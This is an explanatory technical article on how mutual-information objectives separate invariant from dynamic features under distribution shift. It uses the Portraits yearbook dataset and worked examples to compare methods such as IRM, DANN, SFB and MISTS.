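# Separating invariant from dynamic features under distribution shift with mutual-information objectives

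## What are invariant and dynamic features, and what does mutual information measure?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers often divide the features a model extracts from its inputs into two kinds. Invariant features keep the same relation to the label from one batch of data to the next. Dynamic features change, sometimes in a predictable pattern. Several methods train the model to store the two kinds in separate parts of its internal representation, and use mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, to keep the parts from overlapping.

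A common test case is a collection of American school photographs known as Portraits, which Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues assembled from digitised yearbooks for *A Century of Portraits* (2015). It contains 37,921 greyscale, front-facing pictures of students who graduated between 1905 and 2013 from 115 high schools in 26 states. The usual task is to classify the student's gender. Much in the pictures hardly changes. The pose and framing follow a fixed yearbook format, and men wear suits throughout the twentieth century. Glasses do change, and so do hairstyles, from the finger waves of the 1930s to the "winged" flip of the 1960s and the perms of the 1980s. Expressions also change. Ginosar and colleagues measured the curvature of the lips and found that smiles widened quickly up to the 1950s, narrowed in the 1960s and then widened again, with women smiling more than men throughout.

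The smile is a good example of a dynamic feature, because it carries some information about gender at any one date, but its relationship to gender changes over time. A classifier with a smile threshold fixed in the 1920s would misclassify more and more men as women over the decades, while one that adjusted its threshold to follow the trend could keep using the feature. *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the separation method MISTS, gives facial contour as an example of what the invariant part might hold and fashion as an example for the dynamic part. These are illustrations rather than findings, and the true division may be less intuitive. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) traced which pixels drove the predictions of convolutional networks on these photographs. The networks concentrated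 on the eyes and lost more accuracy on later years than simpler models did, even though one might expect the eyes to be a stable feature.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs from before 1970. Its accuracy was 97.99% on held-out photographs from the same years but fell to 79.50% on later ones.

### Domains and the ways they shift

Throughout, x stands for the input (here a photograph), y for the label, and D for the domain, meaning a batch of data from one distribution. The invariant part of the representation is z_c and the dynamic part is z_t. In Portraits, the natural domain is a span of years. Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, split the collection into 34 spans of a little over three years each. They train on the first 19, tune on the next five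 and test on the last ten. The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, since the distribution may not change at each one. Qin and colleagues also build a sequence of domains that isn't ordered by time, by rotating handwritten digits a little further at each step.

Evolving domain generalization, also called temporal domain generalization, is the task of learning from labelled domains D_1, …, D_T in order and then predicting well on the domains that follow, without training on any data from them. Qin and colleagues also assume that the distance between two neighbouring distributions never exceeds some bound ε. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because past data would not help predict later domains if the distributions could change arbitrarily. One of their synthetic datasets reverses every label from the sixth domain onwards, and they concede that their method may not cope well with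 such an abrupt change. *FreKoo++* (2026) gives a more recent formulation that also covers domains arriving at uneven intervals. The task there is to produce classifier parameters for any chosen future date.

Ordinary domain generalization also withholds the target data, but it treats the training domains as an unordered set. Applied to Portraits, it would give the same result if someone shuffled the 34 periods, so it could not use the trend toward wider smiles. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) distinguishes domain adaptation from domain generalization by access to the target domain. Someone adapting a classifier to the 2000s would have photographs from the 2000s, usually without labels.

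What changes between domains can be the inputs, the relation between inputs and labels, or both. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed, as when long hair becomes more common among the students but any given photograph still points to the same answer. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input deserves a different label, or different odds, at different dates. (The proportions of the labels can shift as well, but in Portraits they are roughly balanced over time.)

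The kind of shift in Portraits depends on what x contains. If x is only the curvature of the lips, the dataset has concept shift, because the same smile suggests a woman in one decade and is a weak clue to gender in another. If x is the whole photograph, the hair and glasses reveal the decade, so the relation between photograph and gender may hardly change. This may be why researchers classify the dataset differently. Qin and colleagues group Portraits with the datasets that have only covariate shift, whereas Holzinger and Colletti describe its accuracy decay as consistent with both covariate and concept shift. Neither paper measures the two separately, and either could reduce accuracy.

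The textbook measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old and new labelling rules over the inputs of the target domain. Chen and Xia prove that this average can take arbitrary values when some of those inputs never occur in the source domain. For example, if no photograph from the 1930s shows a certain hairstyle of the 1980s, the 1930s data do not determine a label for it. They instead use optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another over as little distance as possible, to pair source inputs with target inputs that are mostly close by. They then compare the label distributions within each pair, which remains well defined when the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

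### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Information theory offers another way to put numbers on these changes, and the same quantities later serve to separate z_c from z_t. Entropy is the uncertainty in a single variable:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A gender label split evenly between two values has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats (one bit), and a label that never varies has an entropy of zero. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative, but differences between entropies remain meaningful.

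The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same variable:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the order of p and q. If p is a 90/10 split and q is a 50/50 split, the divergence is 0.37 nats, and swapping them gives 0.51 nats.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. It also equals the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

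I(A;B) = KL(p(a,b) ‖ p(a)p(b)) = H(A) − H(A|B)

The measure is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when A and B are independent. Its conditional form repeats the comparison within each value of a third variable and averages the results:

I(A;B|C) = E_c [KL(p(a,b|c) ‖ p(a|c)p(b|c))] = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C)

Conditioning on the label can remove all the mutual information between two features. Suppose one feature comes from the face and another from the fashion of the day, and that each reveals gender perfectly but they have nothing else in common. Within a single period with an even gender split, their mutual information is ln 2 nats, because each predicts the other through gender, but it falls to zero once we condition on gender. This matters for any method that pushes I(z_c;z_t) towards zero, since two features that are both good for classification will tend to depend on each other through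 the label.

A chain rule connects the two forms, and Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use it to split distribution shift into the two kinds described above:

I(x,y;D) = I(x;D) + I(y;D|x)

The left side of the equation is the total shift, or how much information an input and its label together give about the domain they came from. On the right side, I(x;D) is covariate shift and I(y;D|x) is concept shift. Federici and colleagues worked with two domains, training and test, and *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends the decomposition to any number of domains.

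Portraits clearly has a positive I(x;D). Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to predict the year of a woman's portrait out of 83 possible years. It identified the exact year 11.31% of the time, against 1.20% for chance, and its median error was four years. In a simple example of pure concept shift, a binary input equals the label in one period and is its opposite in another, with equal amounts of data from both. The inputs have the same distribution in both periods, so I(x;D) = 0. x alone doesn't help predict y, but x and the date together determine it, so I(y;D|x) = ln 2.

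The concept term is also a lower bound on prediction error. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* proves that for any predictor that uses x but not D, the average KL divergence from the true label distribution to the predicted one is at least I(y;D|x). Federici and colleagues derive a two-domain version, showing that training and test errors cannot both be zero under concept shift. They also note that nobody can compute the term at training time because it involves the test distribution.

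A problem similar to that of non-overlapping inputs arises when x identifies its domain with certainty. D then adds no information once x is known, so I(y;D|x) is zero however the labels change, and all of the shift counts as covariate shift. This zero doesn't show that a classifier will work on new inputs it was never trained on. A network can date a school photograph to within a few years, so a low value for concept shift in Portraits would be weak evidence that a fixed classifier is safe.

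### Correlation, and why not to use it

When two variables are jointly Gaussian, mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ. Knowing B shrinks the variance of A by the factor 1 − ρ², and the entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the difference between H(A) and H(A|B) is

I(A;B) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats of mutual information, and 0.9 gives 0.83. This value grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The formula also provides known answers for checking an estimator.

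Outside the Gaussian case, two variables can have zero correlation and still have positive mutual information. Let A take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let B be A². The correlation is zero because the contributions from A = −1 and A = 1 cancel. But A determines B completely, and the mutual information is 0.64 nats. A penalty on correlation would miss this dependence. Neural networks often produce such nonlinear relations, so a method meant to keep all information about z_c out of z_t needs the stronger criterion of zero mutual information. Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable, which is useful because the coordinates of a learned feature have no natural scale or orientation.

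Mutual information is harder to compute than correlation, which needs only averages over the sample. The definition of I(A;B) requires the densities p(a,b), p(a) and p(b), which are unknown for learned features. Only a finite set of feature vectors is available. Counting how many vectors fall into each cell of a grid works for one or two dimensions, but a 20-dimensional feature with ten bins per dimension has 10²⁰ cells, almost all of which would be empty. The features also change with every training step, so the estimate has to be updated throughout training.

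### The variational autoencoder and the ELBO

Most methods that separate z_c from z_t start from the variational autoencoder, a model that learns a compact code z for each input x. Its prior p(z), the distribution of codes before any data come in, is usually a standard normal. A neural network, the decoder p(x|z), turns a code into a distribution over inputs. Another network, the encoder q(z|x), takes an input and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over codes.

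Ideally one would choose the networks so that the training data are as probable as possible, that is, maximise ln p(x). This requires summing over every code that might have produced x, which is infeasible. The way round it is an identity, which Qin and colleagues derive for their own, larger model and which for a single code reads

ln p(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) + E_q [ln p(x,z) − ln q(z|x)]

Here p(z|x) is the true distribution of codes given the input, which is unknown. But a KL divergence cannot be negative, so the remaining term can never exceed ln p(x). That term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training maximises it instead. Writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) gives the form that practitioners use:

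ELBO = E_q [ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E_q [ln p(x|z)], is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from codes sampled from the encoder. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it amounts to a squared-error penalty on the pixels. The KL term keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. For a standard normal prior, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each coordinate of the code, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the encoder. The KL term falls to zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every photograph, but the code is then noise that carries no information about the photograph. Training settles somewhere between that extreme and a code that records every detail. To let gradients pass through the random sampling, the model draws noise ε from a standard normal and sets z = μ + σε.

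The KL term has a direct link to mutual information. Averaged over the data, it splits exactly into two parts:

E_x [KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I_q(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The subscript q means that the encoder defines the joint distribution. The distribution q(z) is the aggregate posterior, which is the encoder's output distribution averaged over all the data. The ordinary ELBO therefore already penalizes every nat of information that the code carries about its input, but it does not separately penalize two parts of the code for carrying the same information. MISTS adds explicit mutual-information terms to a sequential version of this objective.

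The density problem also affects those terms, in a milder form. The encoder gives an explicit formula for q(z|x), but I_q(x;z) also depends on q(z), which for Portraits is a mixture of one normal distribution per training photograph. Computing q(z) exactly would mean running the encoder over the whole training set after every update, so in practice training uses estimates from small batches.

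## Why keep dynamic features instead of discarding them?

The simplest way to deal with a feature whose relation to the label keeps changing is to leave it out of the classifier. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) makes the best-known case for doing so. In its opening example, most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another. This difference suggests that the link between cows and grass isn't fixed. The link between an animal's shape and its label doesn't vary in this way, so a classifier that uses only shape should also work on photographs from somewhere new.

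### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, turns this idea into a training objective. The aim is to find a representation h(x) on which one classifier w is the best possible classifier in every training domain at once:

minimise Σ_i R_i(w∘h), subject to w being optimal for h in every training domain D_i

Here R_i is the average loss in domain D_i. For the usual losses, the constraint means that the expected label given h(x) is the same in every domain. The smile in Portraits violates this constraint because the best smile threshold differs between the 1920s and the 1950s.

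The exact problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own optimization. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, which multiplies the predictor's output by a dummy number fixed at 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that number. A large gradient means rescaling the predictor would lower its loss in that domain, so it cannot be optimal there.

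A small regression problem from the same paper shows what the method should achieve. A variable X₁ causes y, and y causes X₂. The variance σ² of X₁ and of the noise in y differs between domains, while X₂ is always y plus noise of variance 1. A regression on X₁ alone has the coefficient 1 in every domain. A regression on both variables has the coefficients 1/(σ²+1) and σ²/(σ²+1), which are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. Ordinary training would therefore rely almost entirely on X₂, which reduces error within the training domains. But Arjovsky and colleagues want to minimize error in the worst possible domain, and an outside influence could set X₂ to any value, such as a million, regardless of y. Only a predictor that puts no weight on X₂ has a finite worst-case error.

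Much of the argument depends on this worst case. That standard is sensible when nobody knows how the next domain will differ, but it may be too strict for domains that drift slowly. Arjovsky and colleagues informally call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The smile's correlation with gender would be spurious by that definition, even though it follows a trend that a model could perhaps learn.

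Finding the invariant predictor is also a problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if the training domains are numerous and varied enough, but only for linear models. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which some features keep their relation to the label and other, "environmental" features do not. In the linear case, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more training domains than environmental dimensions. Qin and colleagues' split of Portraits has 19 training periods, so this result would cover at most 18 such dimensions, which seems few for hair, glasses, clothing and photographic style together. In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost identically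 to the invariant one on the training data, but its accuracy falls to almost zero once the environmental correlations reverse.

Later work found that methods meant to discard spurious features can also learn invariant features unevenly. *DivIL* (2025) tested IRMv1 and VREx, a method that penalizes differences in loss between domains, on synthetic data with eight invariant and eight spurious features. Both methods learned some invariant features less well than others, a problem the paper calls over-invariance. Discarding unstable features nevertheless remains an active line of research. *GRIT* (2025) uses differences between paired examples to identify unstable directions in pretrained features, then projects those directions out before fitting a classifier. The paper proves a bound on target-domain error under assumptions about the noise and the shift. The remaining sensitivity to unstable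 directions depends on the number of pairs and how noisy they are.

### What an invariant classifier gives up

Even if training recovers the invariant features perfectly, the classifier may still be worse than it could be, because the features it ignores may carry information about the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish their best invariant predictor from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible expected loss in a given domain because it also uses the environmental features.

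Xie and colleagues build their argument for MISTS on the same model, with the addition that the changing part has a history. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it determines the average position of both parts of the representation:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I),  z_t ~ N(y·μ_t, σ_t² I)

The vector μ_c is the same in every domain. The vector μ_t changes, and its value in each domain depends on its earlier values. The input x is some function of z_c and z_t that loses no information about either. Given the label, the two parts are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds simply add:

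ln [p(y=1|z_c,z_t) / p(y=−1|z_c,z_t)] = 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + 2μ_t·z_t/σ_t²

An invariant classifier keeps the first term and drops the second. Xie and colleagues prove that a classifier using only a strict subset of the informative features has a strictly higher logistic loss than the Bayes classifier of the same domain. This is because the Bayes classifier minimises the expected loss at every value of z, so any classifier that gives different probabilities on inputs that occur with nonzero probability has a higher loss overall. The theorem assumes that every feature has nonzero weight in the log-odds and that none is a linear combination of the others. Dropping features also lowers accuracy if they sometimes outweigh the kept features and favour the opposite class, but otherwise it changes only the classifier's confidence and not its predictions.

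The lowest achievable logistic loss is H(y|z_c) with the invariant part z_c alone and H(y|z_c,z_t) with both z_c and the dynamic part z_t. Discarding z_t therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by the conditional mutual information I(z_t;y|z_c), which is zero if z_t adds no information about the label y once z_c is known.

However, the theorem compares the invariant classifier with the future domain's Bayes classifier, whose weight on z_t is 2μ_t/σ_t². It shows that a better classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from past data, because μ_t has not been observed for a future domain. The theorem would also apply if cows moved to the desert and camels to the pasture. The new domain's Bayes classifier would still use the landscape, but with the opposite sign. The theorem therefore doesn't separate useful trends from misleading correlations, and the case for keeping z_t has to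 rest on how predictable its drift is.

### How good does the forecast have to be?

A one-dimensional version of the model shows how much depends on the forecast. Let z_c have mean y and z_t have mean m·y, both with variance 1. In the training domain m = 1, so the best classifier predicts the sign of z_c + z_t. The table compares three classifiers in a later domain, where m may be different: one that uses only z_c, one that keeps the training weights, and one that uses the correct weights for the new m.

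| m in the new domain | z_c alone | Old classifier (z_c + z_t) | Correctly updated classifier (z_c + m·z_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 92.1% |

With no drift, the dynamic feature adds eight percentage points of accuracy. If its relation to the label reverses, the old classifier does no better than chance, while the updated classifier is as accurate as before, because the reversed feature is just as informative as the original. If the classifier isn't updated, keeping the feature is better than using z_c alone only while m stays above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

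A method for evolving domains would normally do something in between, by forecasting a value m̂ and predicting the sign of z_c + m̂·z_t. Its accuracy is

Φ((1 + m̂m) / √(1 + m̂²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If m̂ has the wrong sign, the result is always worse than z_c alone. If the sign is right and m is at least 1 in size, any forecast improves on z_c alone. For weaker features there is a limit on overestimates: with m between 0 and 1, the forecast helps as long as m̂ is positive and below 2m/(1 − m²). When m is 0.5, that allows any forecast up to 1.33. When m is 0.2, the limit is about 0.42, or roughly twice the true value. So a forecast can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, but it has to get the direction right, and it should be cautious about features that are losing their connection to the label.

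In the same example, the worst-case argument for IRM holds if m could be anything between −1 and 1, because no fixed weight on z_t would then guarantee more than the 84.1% accuracy that z_c gives by itself. But if the drift is slow enough to keep m between 0.5 and 1, a classifier using z_c + 0.5·z_t is right at least 86.8% of the time, so discarding z_t is no longer the safest choice. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what one may assume about the next domain. Qin and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they bound the distance between neighbouring domains, although this bound constrains domains less the further ahead they are.

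### Evidence and context

In the example so far, z_t is direct evidence about the label, so someone who saw only z_t could guess y better than chance. A dynamic feature can also help as context, by changing what z_c indicates about y. A purely contextual feature has I(z_t;y) = 0 but I(z_t;y|z_c) > 0.

The rotation angle of a handwritten digit is a natural example. If the angles are distributed the same way for all ten digits, the angle alone gives no information about which digit it is. But an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, so knowing the angle helps tell apart shapes that would otherwise be ambiguous. In an extreme case, z_c and z_t are two independent fair coins, and y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. As with the input and the date in the earlier example of pure concept shift, only the pair determines y, and I(z_t;y|z_c) is ln 2. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023),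 which proposes a way to use unstable features safely, also gives a pair of independent binary features as a case where training on the unstable feature alone cannot work.

The Gaussian model behind the MISTS theorem assumes that z_c and z_t are independent given the label. Under that assumption, a z_t that carries no information about y on its own adds none to z_c either, so the model can't represent a feature that helps only as context. The theorem therefore covers the smile, at least roughly, but not the rotation angle. MISTS may still use context on rotated digits, where z_t alone gives chance accuracy, but adding it to z_c raises accuracy slightly.

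When every image in a domain has the same rotation, knowing the angle helps only to the extent that z_c is not invariant, as when it still encodes a 6 and an upside-down 9 the same way. A perfectly invariant z_c would have the same relation to the label at every angle, so the angle would add nothing. Context that varies within a domain, like the second coin, can help even when z_c is perfectly invariant.

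The distinction between evidence and context also affects separation. A penalty on I(z_c;z_t) has no effect on the two coins because they are independent. In the Gaussian example with m = 1, however, the shared label gives z_c and z_t a correlation of 0.5, so a strong enough penalty would make the model discard some of this useful information. Under drift, the danger with evidence is that its relation to the label reverses. Context can cause errors even if the joint rule for interpreting z_c and z_t is constant, because a new domain may bring an angle absent from the training data.

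### Using the features that change

*Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) made an earlier case for keeping both kinds of feature, for domains with no time order. Bui and colleagues point out that a photograph's background can help tell a dog from a fish, though a sketch may have no background. Their theorem states that the label information in a source domain equals the information in the invariant representation plus a positive amount ε, which a method that keeps only invariant features loses. Like the MISTS theorem, it concerns information within a domain. They acknowledge that information specific to a source domain may not be relevant to the target.

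The mDSDI method trains one encoder so that a discriminator cannot tell which domain its output came from, and another so that a classifier can identify the domain. A penalty pushes the covariance between the two outputs towards zero, which removes linear dependence but not other kinds. Training also simulates the move to a new domain by repeatedly holding out one source domain and adjusting the domain-specific encoder and the label classifier so that learning from the other domains also reduces the loss on the held-out one.

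Bui and colleagues tested the idea by colouring the backgrounds of handwritten digits. Each of three source domains had its own digit colour and its own assignment of background colours to digits. The invariant features alone gave 65.7% accuracy on the target domain, the domain-specific features alone 70.7%, and the full method 89.7%. However, each digit's background in the target domain was similar to its background in one of the source domains. This is close to the m = 1 row of the table, where keeping the feature is bound to help if the model learns it properly. The gain was much smaller on seven standard benchmarks, where mDSDI averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 67.5% for CORAL, which aligns features across domains. Bui and colleagues leave proving when domain-specific features do harm as an open problem.

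*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* objects that mDSDI uses the unstable features in the same way in the new domain as in the old ones. Its own method, Stable Feature Boosting or SFB, learns their new relation to the label from unlabelled test data. The stable features first supply provisional labels for the new examples. SFB then trains a classifier to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features, and corrects its output for the errors the provisional labels contain:

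p(y=1|z_t) = [p(ŷ=1|z_t) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Here ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies on the two classes, which SFB can estimate without true labels. Finally, SFB adds the log-odds from the stable and unstable features and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency to avoid counting that frequency twice.

One of the synthetic tests shows why the correction matters. The stable feature agrees with a binary label 75% of the time in every domain. The unstable feature agrees 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. SFB draws each provisional label at random with the probability that the stable feature implies, so the label is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that a positive unstable feature means a 40% chance of a positive label. The correction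 formula gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the true value. In the experiment, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy, IRM 74.9% and SFB 89.2%, out of a possible 90%. But weak provisional labels require more data. By the paper's measure of statistical efficiency, an unlabelled example here is worth about a quarter of a labelled one.

The correction is exact only if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, which is also the condition in the Gaussian model. SFB still reached 88.6% accuracy on a synthetic dataset that breaks this condition, and the paper offers only tentative explanations. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation improved accuracy by two to three points in each of the four domains. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. SFB learns from the unstable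 features separately, so it would gain nothing from a feature that is pure context.

SFB can do without a forecast only because it has examples from the new domain. In the one-dimensional model, even unlabelled examples would be enough to tell that m had become −1, because z_c and z_t would be negatively correlated. Evolving domain generalization doesn't allow training on such examples, so a method like MISTS has to infer the new relation from the trend in past domains.

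## Which mutual-information terms make a feature stable across domains?

A learned feature z can be stable in two senses. Its distribution may be the same in every domain (I(z;D) = 0), or each of its values may imply the same label probabilities in every domain (I(y;D|z) = 0). Neither condition implies the other. If the share of smiling students in Portraits had stayed constant while smiling became more common among men and less common among women, the smile would satisfy only I(z;D) = 0. If smiles had become more common but a smile, or the lack of one, always implied the same odds that the student was a woman, it would satisfy only I(y;D|z) = 0.

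The chain rule that splits distribution shift into covariate and concept shift connects the two conditions, because it also holds for z in place of x, and in either order:

I(z;D) + I(y;D|z) = I(y;D) + I(z;D|y)

On the right, I(y;D) measures how much the label frequencies differ between domains, and I(z;D|y) measures how much the feature's distribution differs between domains within each class. None of the four terms can be negative, so if the label frequencies differ, no feature can make both I(z;D) and I(y;D|z) zero.

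### Hiding the domain from a classifier

Since I(z;D) = H(D) − H(D|z) and the data fix H(D), making z independent of the domain means making the domain as hard as possible to guess from z. A domain classifier can measure this difficulty. Its average loss L_D is never below H(D|z), so H(D) − L_D is a lower bound on I(z;D), and the bound is exact for the best possible classifier. If the 19 training periods of Portraits have equal numbers of photographs, H(D) is ln 19, or 2.94 nats. A domain classifier with a loss of 1.94 nats would then show that z carries at least one nat of information about the period.

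Domain-adversarial training (DANN; Ganin et al., 2016) turns this measurement into an objective. An encoder maps x to z, which goes to both a label classifier and a domain classifier. The domain classifier learns to reduce L_D, while the encoder learns to reduce the label loss minus λL_D, which pushes it to increase L_D. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both updates if the gradient from the domain classifier changes sign before it reaches the encoder. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes the procedure as a zero-sum game between two networks. Because H(D) − L_D is only a lower bound on I(z; D), a weak domain classifier may do no better than chance even when z still contains information about the domain.

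A constant z is independent of the domain but useless for prediction, so DANN also needs the label loss. Even together, domain independence and a low label loss do not guarantee accurate predictions in a new domain. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. If the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so I(z;D) = 0. But each point now has opposite labels in the two domains, so any prediction is wrong in exactly one of them and the two error rates sum to 100%.

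With equal amounts of data from each domain, the total shift in this example is ln 2 nats both before and after the encoding. The encoder has converted covariate shift into concept shift. In domain adaptation, the target has no labels, so training can't detect the concept shift. Evolving domain generalization has labels for all its training domains, so the label loss would rule out this encoder if both domains were used in training, but not if one were a future domain.

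### The cost when label frequencies differ

Suppose 80% of the examples in domain A are positive, but only 20% in domain B. If z has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses z alone predicts "positive" at the same rate r in both. It must be wrong on at least |0.8 − r| of the examples in A and |r − 0.2| of those in B. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 60%, even if x determines y perfectly. A classifier with no errors in A would be wrong on at least 60% of the examples in B. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which studies demographic groups rather than domains, shows that the error rate in the worse-off group is at least half the difference in label frequencies, or 30% in this example.

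Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ [d(y) − d(z)]²

Here ε_A and ε_B are the error rates, and d(y) and d(z) are the distances between the two domains' label distributions and feature distributions. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and the bound applies when d(y) is at least as large as d(z). The bound is loose. It guarantees only 14 points of error, rather than 60, for the 80/20 example with perfect alignment. But it shows that the guaranteed minimum error shrinks as z is allowed to differ more between domains. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for demographic groups. A feature that reveals y completely must carry at least I(y;D) about the domain, which is 0.19 nats in this example. A strong penalty on I(z;D)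 removes some of this domain information, and label information with it.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images whose label frequencies differ. In all four transfer tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the bound, but the experiment doesn't isolate label frequency as the cause, because the encoder might also have matched the wrong digits with each other, as in the interval example.

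Portraits has roughly balanced labels, so it avoids this problem, but other time-ordered datasets may not. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Caltran, a set of traffic-camera images in which most images with vehicles were taken during the day and those without were taken in the evening or at night. If the domains are times of day, a feature independent of the domain would have to lose much of the information about whether a vehicle is present.

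### Comparing a classifier that knows the domain with one that doesn't

A penalty on I(y;D|z) acts on the relation between feature and label directly. The definition of conditional mutual information gives

I(y;D|z) = H(y|z) − H(y|z,D)

Each entropy is the lowest loss a classifier can reach with that information, so the difference is how much knowing the domain lowers the loss. If the difference is zero, z predicts the label in the same way in every domain.

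Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which I(z;D) is zero but the feature is unstable. A binary z takes each value half the time in both domains, but it agrees with a binary label y 90% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other. A classifier trained in one domain has an error rate of 10% there and 90% in the other. With equal amounts of training data from both domains, a classifier without access to D can only guess, with a loss of 0.69 nats, while one with access to D has a loss of 0.33. The gap of 0.37 nats is I(y;D|z).

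Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, train a network on this gap. Their objective, the invariant information bottleneck or IIB, is

maximise I(z;y) − λ I(y;D|z) − β I(z;x)

The encoder feeds a domain-blind label classifier, which receives only z and has loss L_i, and a domain-aware one, which receives z and D and has loss L_d. The encoder and the domain-blind classifier jointly minimise L_i + λ(L_i − L_d) + βL_z, while the domain-aware classifier minimises L_d. Keeping L_i low keeps I(z;y) high. L_z is the same kind of KL term as in a variational autoencoder and is an upper bound on I(z;x). The gap L_i − L_d measures how much the relation between z and the label varies across domains. It compares two full classifiers, which may be nonlinear, whereas the gradient penalty of IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the predictor would help.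 The gap is accurate only if both classifiers are close to the best possible. If the domain-aware classifier learns too slowly, the gap looks small even though the relation varies.

A feature's accuracy can vary across domains even when its relationship to the label stays the same. In another example from Nguyen and colleagues, z = 0 implies the label 0 with 90% probability and z = 1 implies the label 1 with 51% probability, in both domains. The error rate is 13.9% when 90% of examples have z = 0, and 45.1% when 90% have z = 1. The old classifier is still the best one that uses z in the new domain, so updating it would not help. The errors occur because z contains too little information about the label, as measured by I(z;y).

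### Why a stable relation is not enough

The condition I(y;D|z) = 0 also does not exclude features that add nothing. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two binary features. One always equals the label, and the other is a spurious copy that matches the label more often than not, at a rate that varies between domains. If z contains both, I(y;D|z) is still zero, because the invariant feature alone determines the label. A linear classifier can give the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the copy a weight of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.75, and make no errors in any training domain. Adding training domains of the same kind would not reveal the problem. But if the copy takes the value 2 in a new domain, the classifier outputs 1 even when the invariant feature is 0.

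The remedy is to choose, from the z that predict equally well, the one that contains the least information about x. For a deterministic encoder, I(z;x) equals the entropy of z. When both labels are equally common, the invariant feature has entropy ln 2. Adding the noisy copy increases the entropy of z, so an entropy penalty removes the copy.

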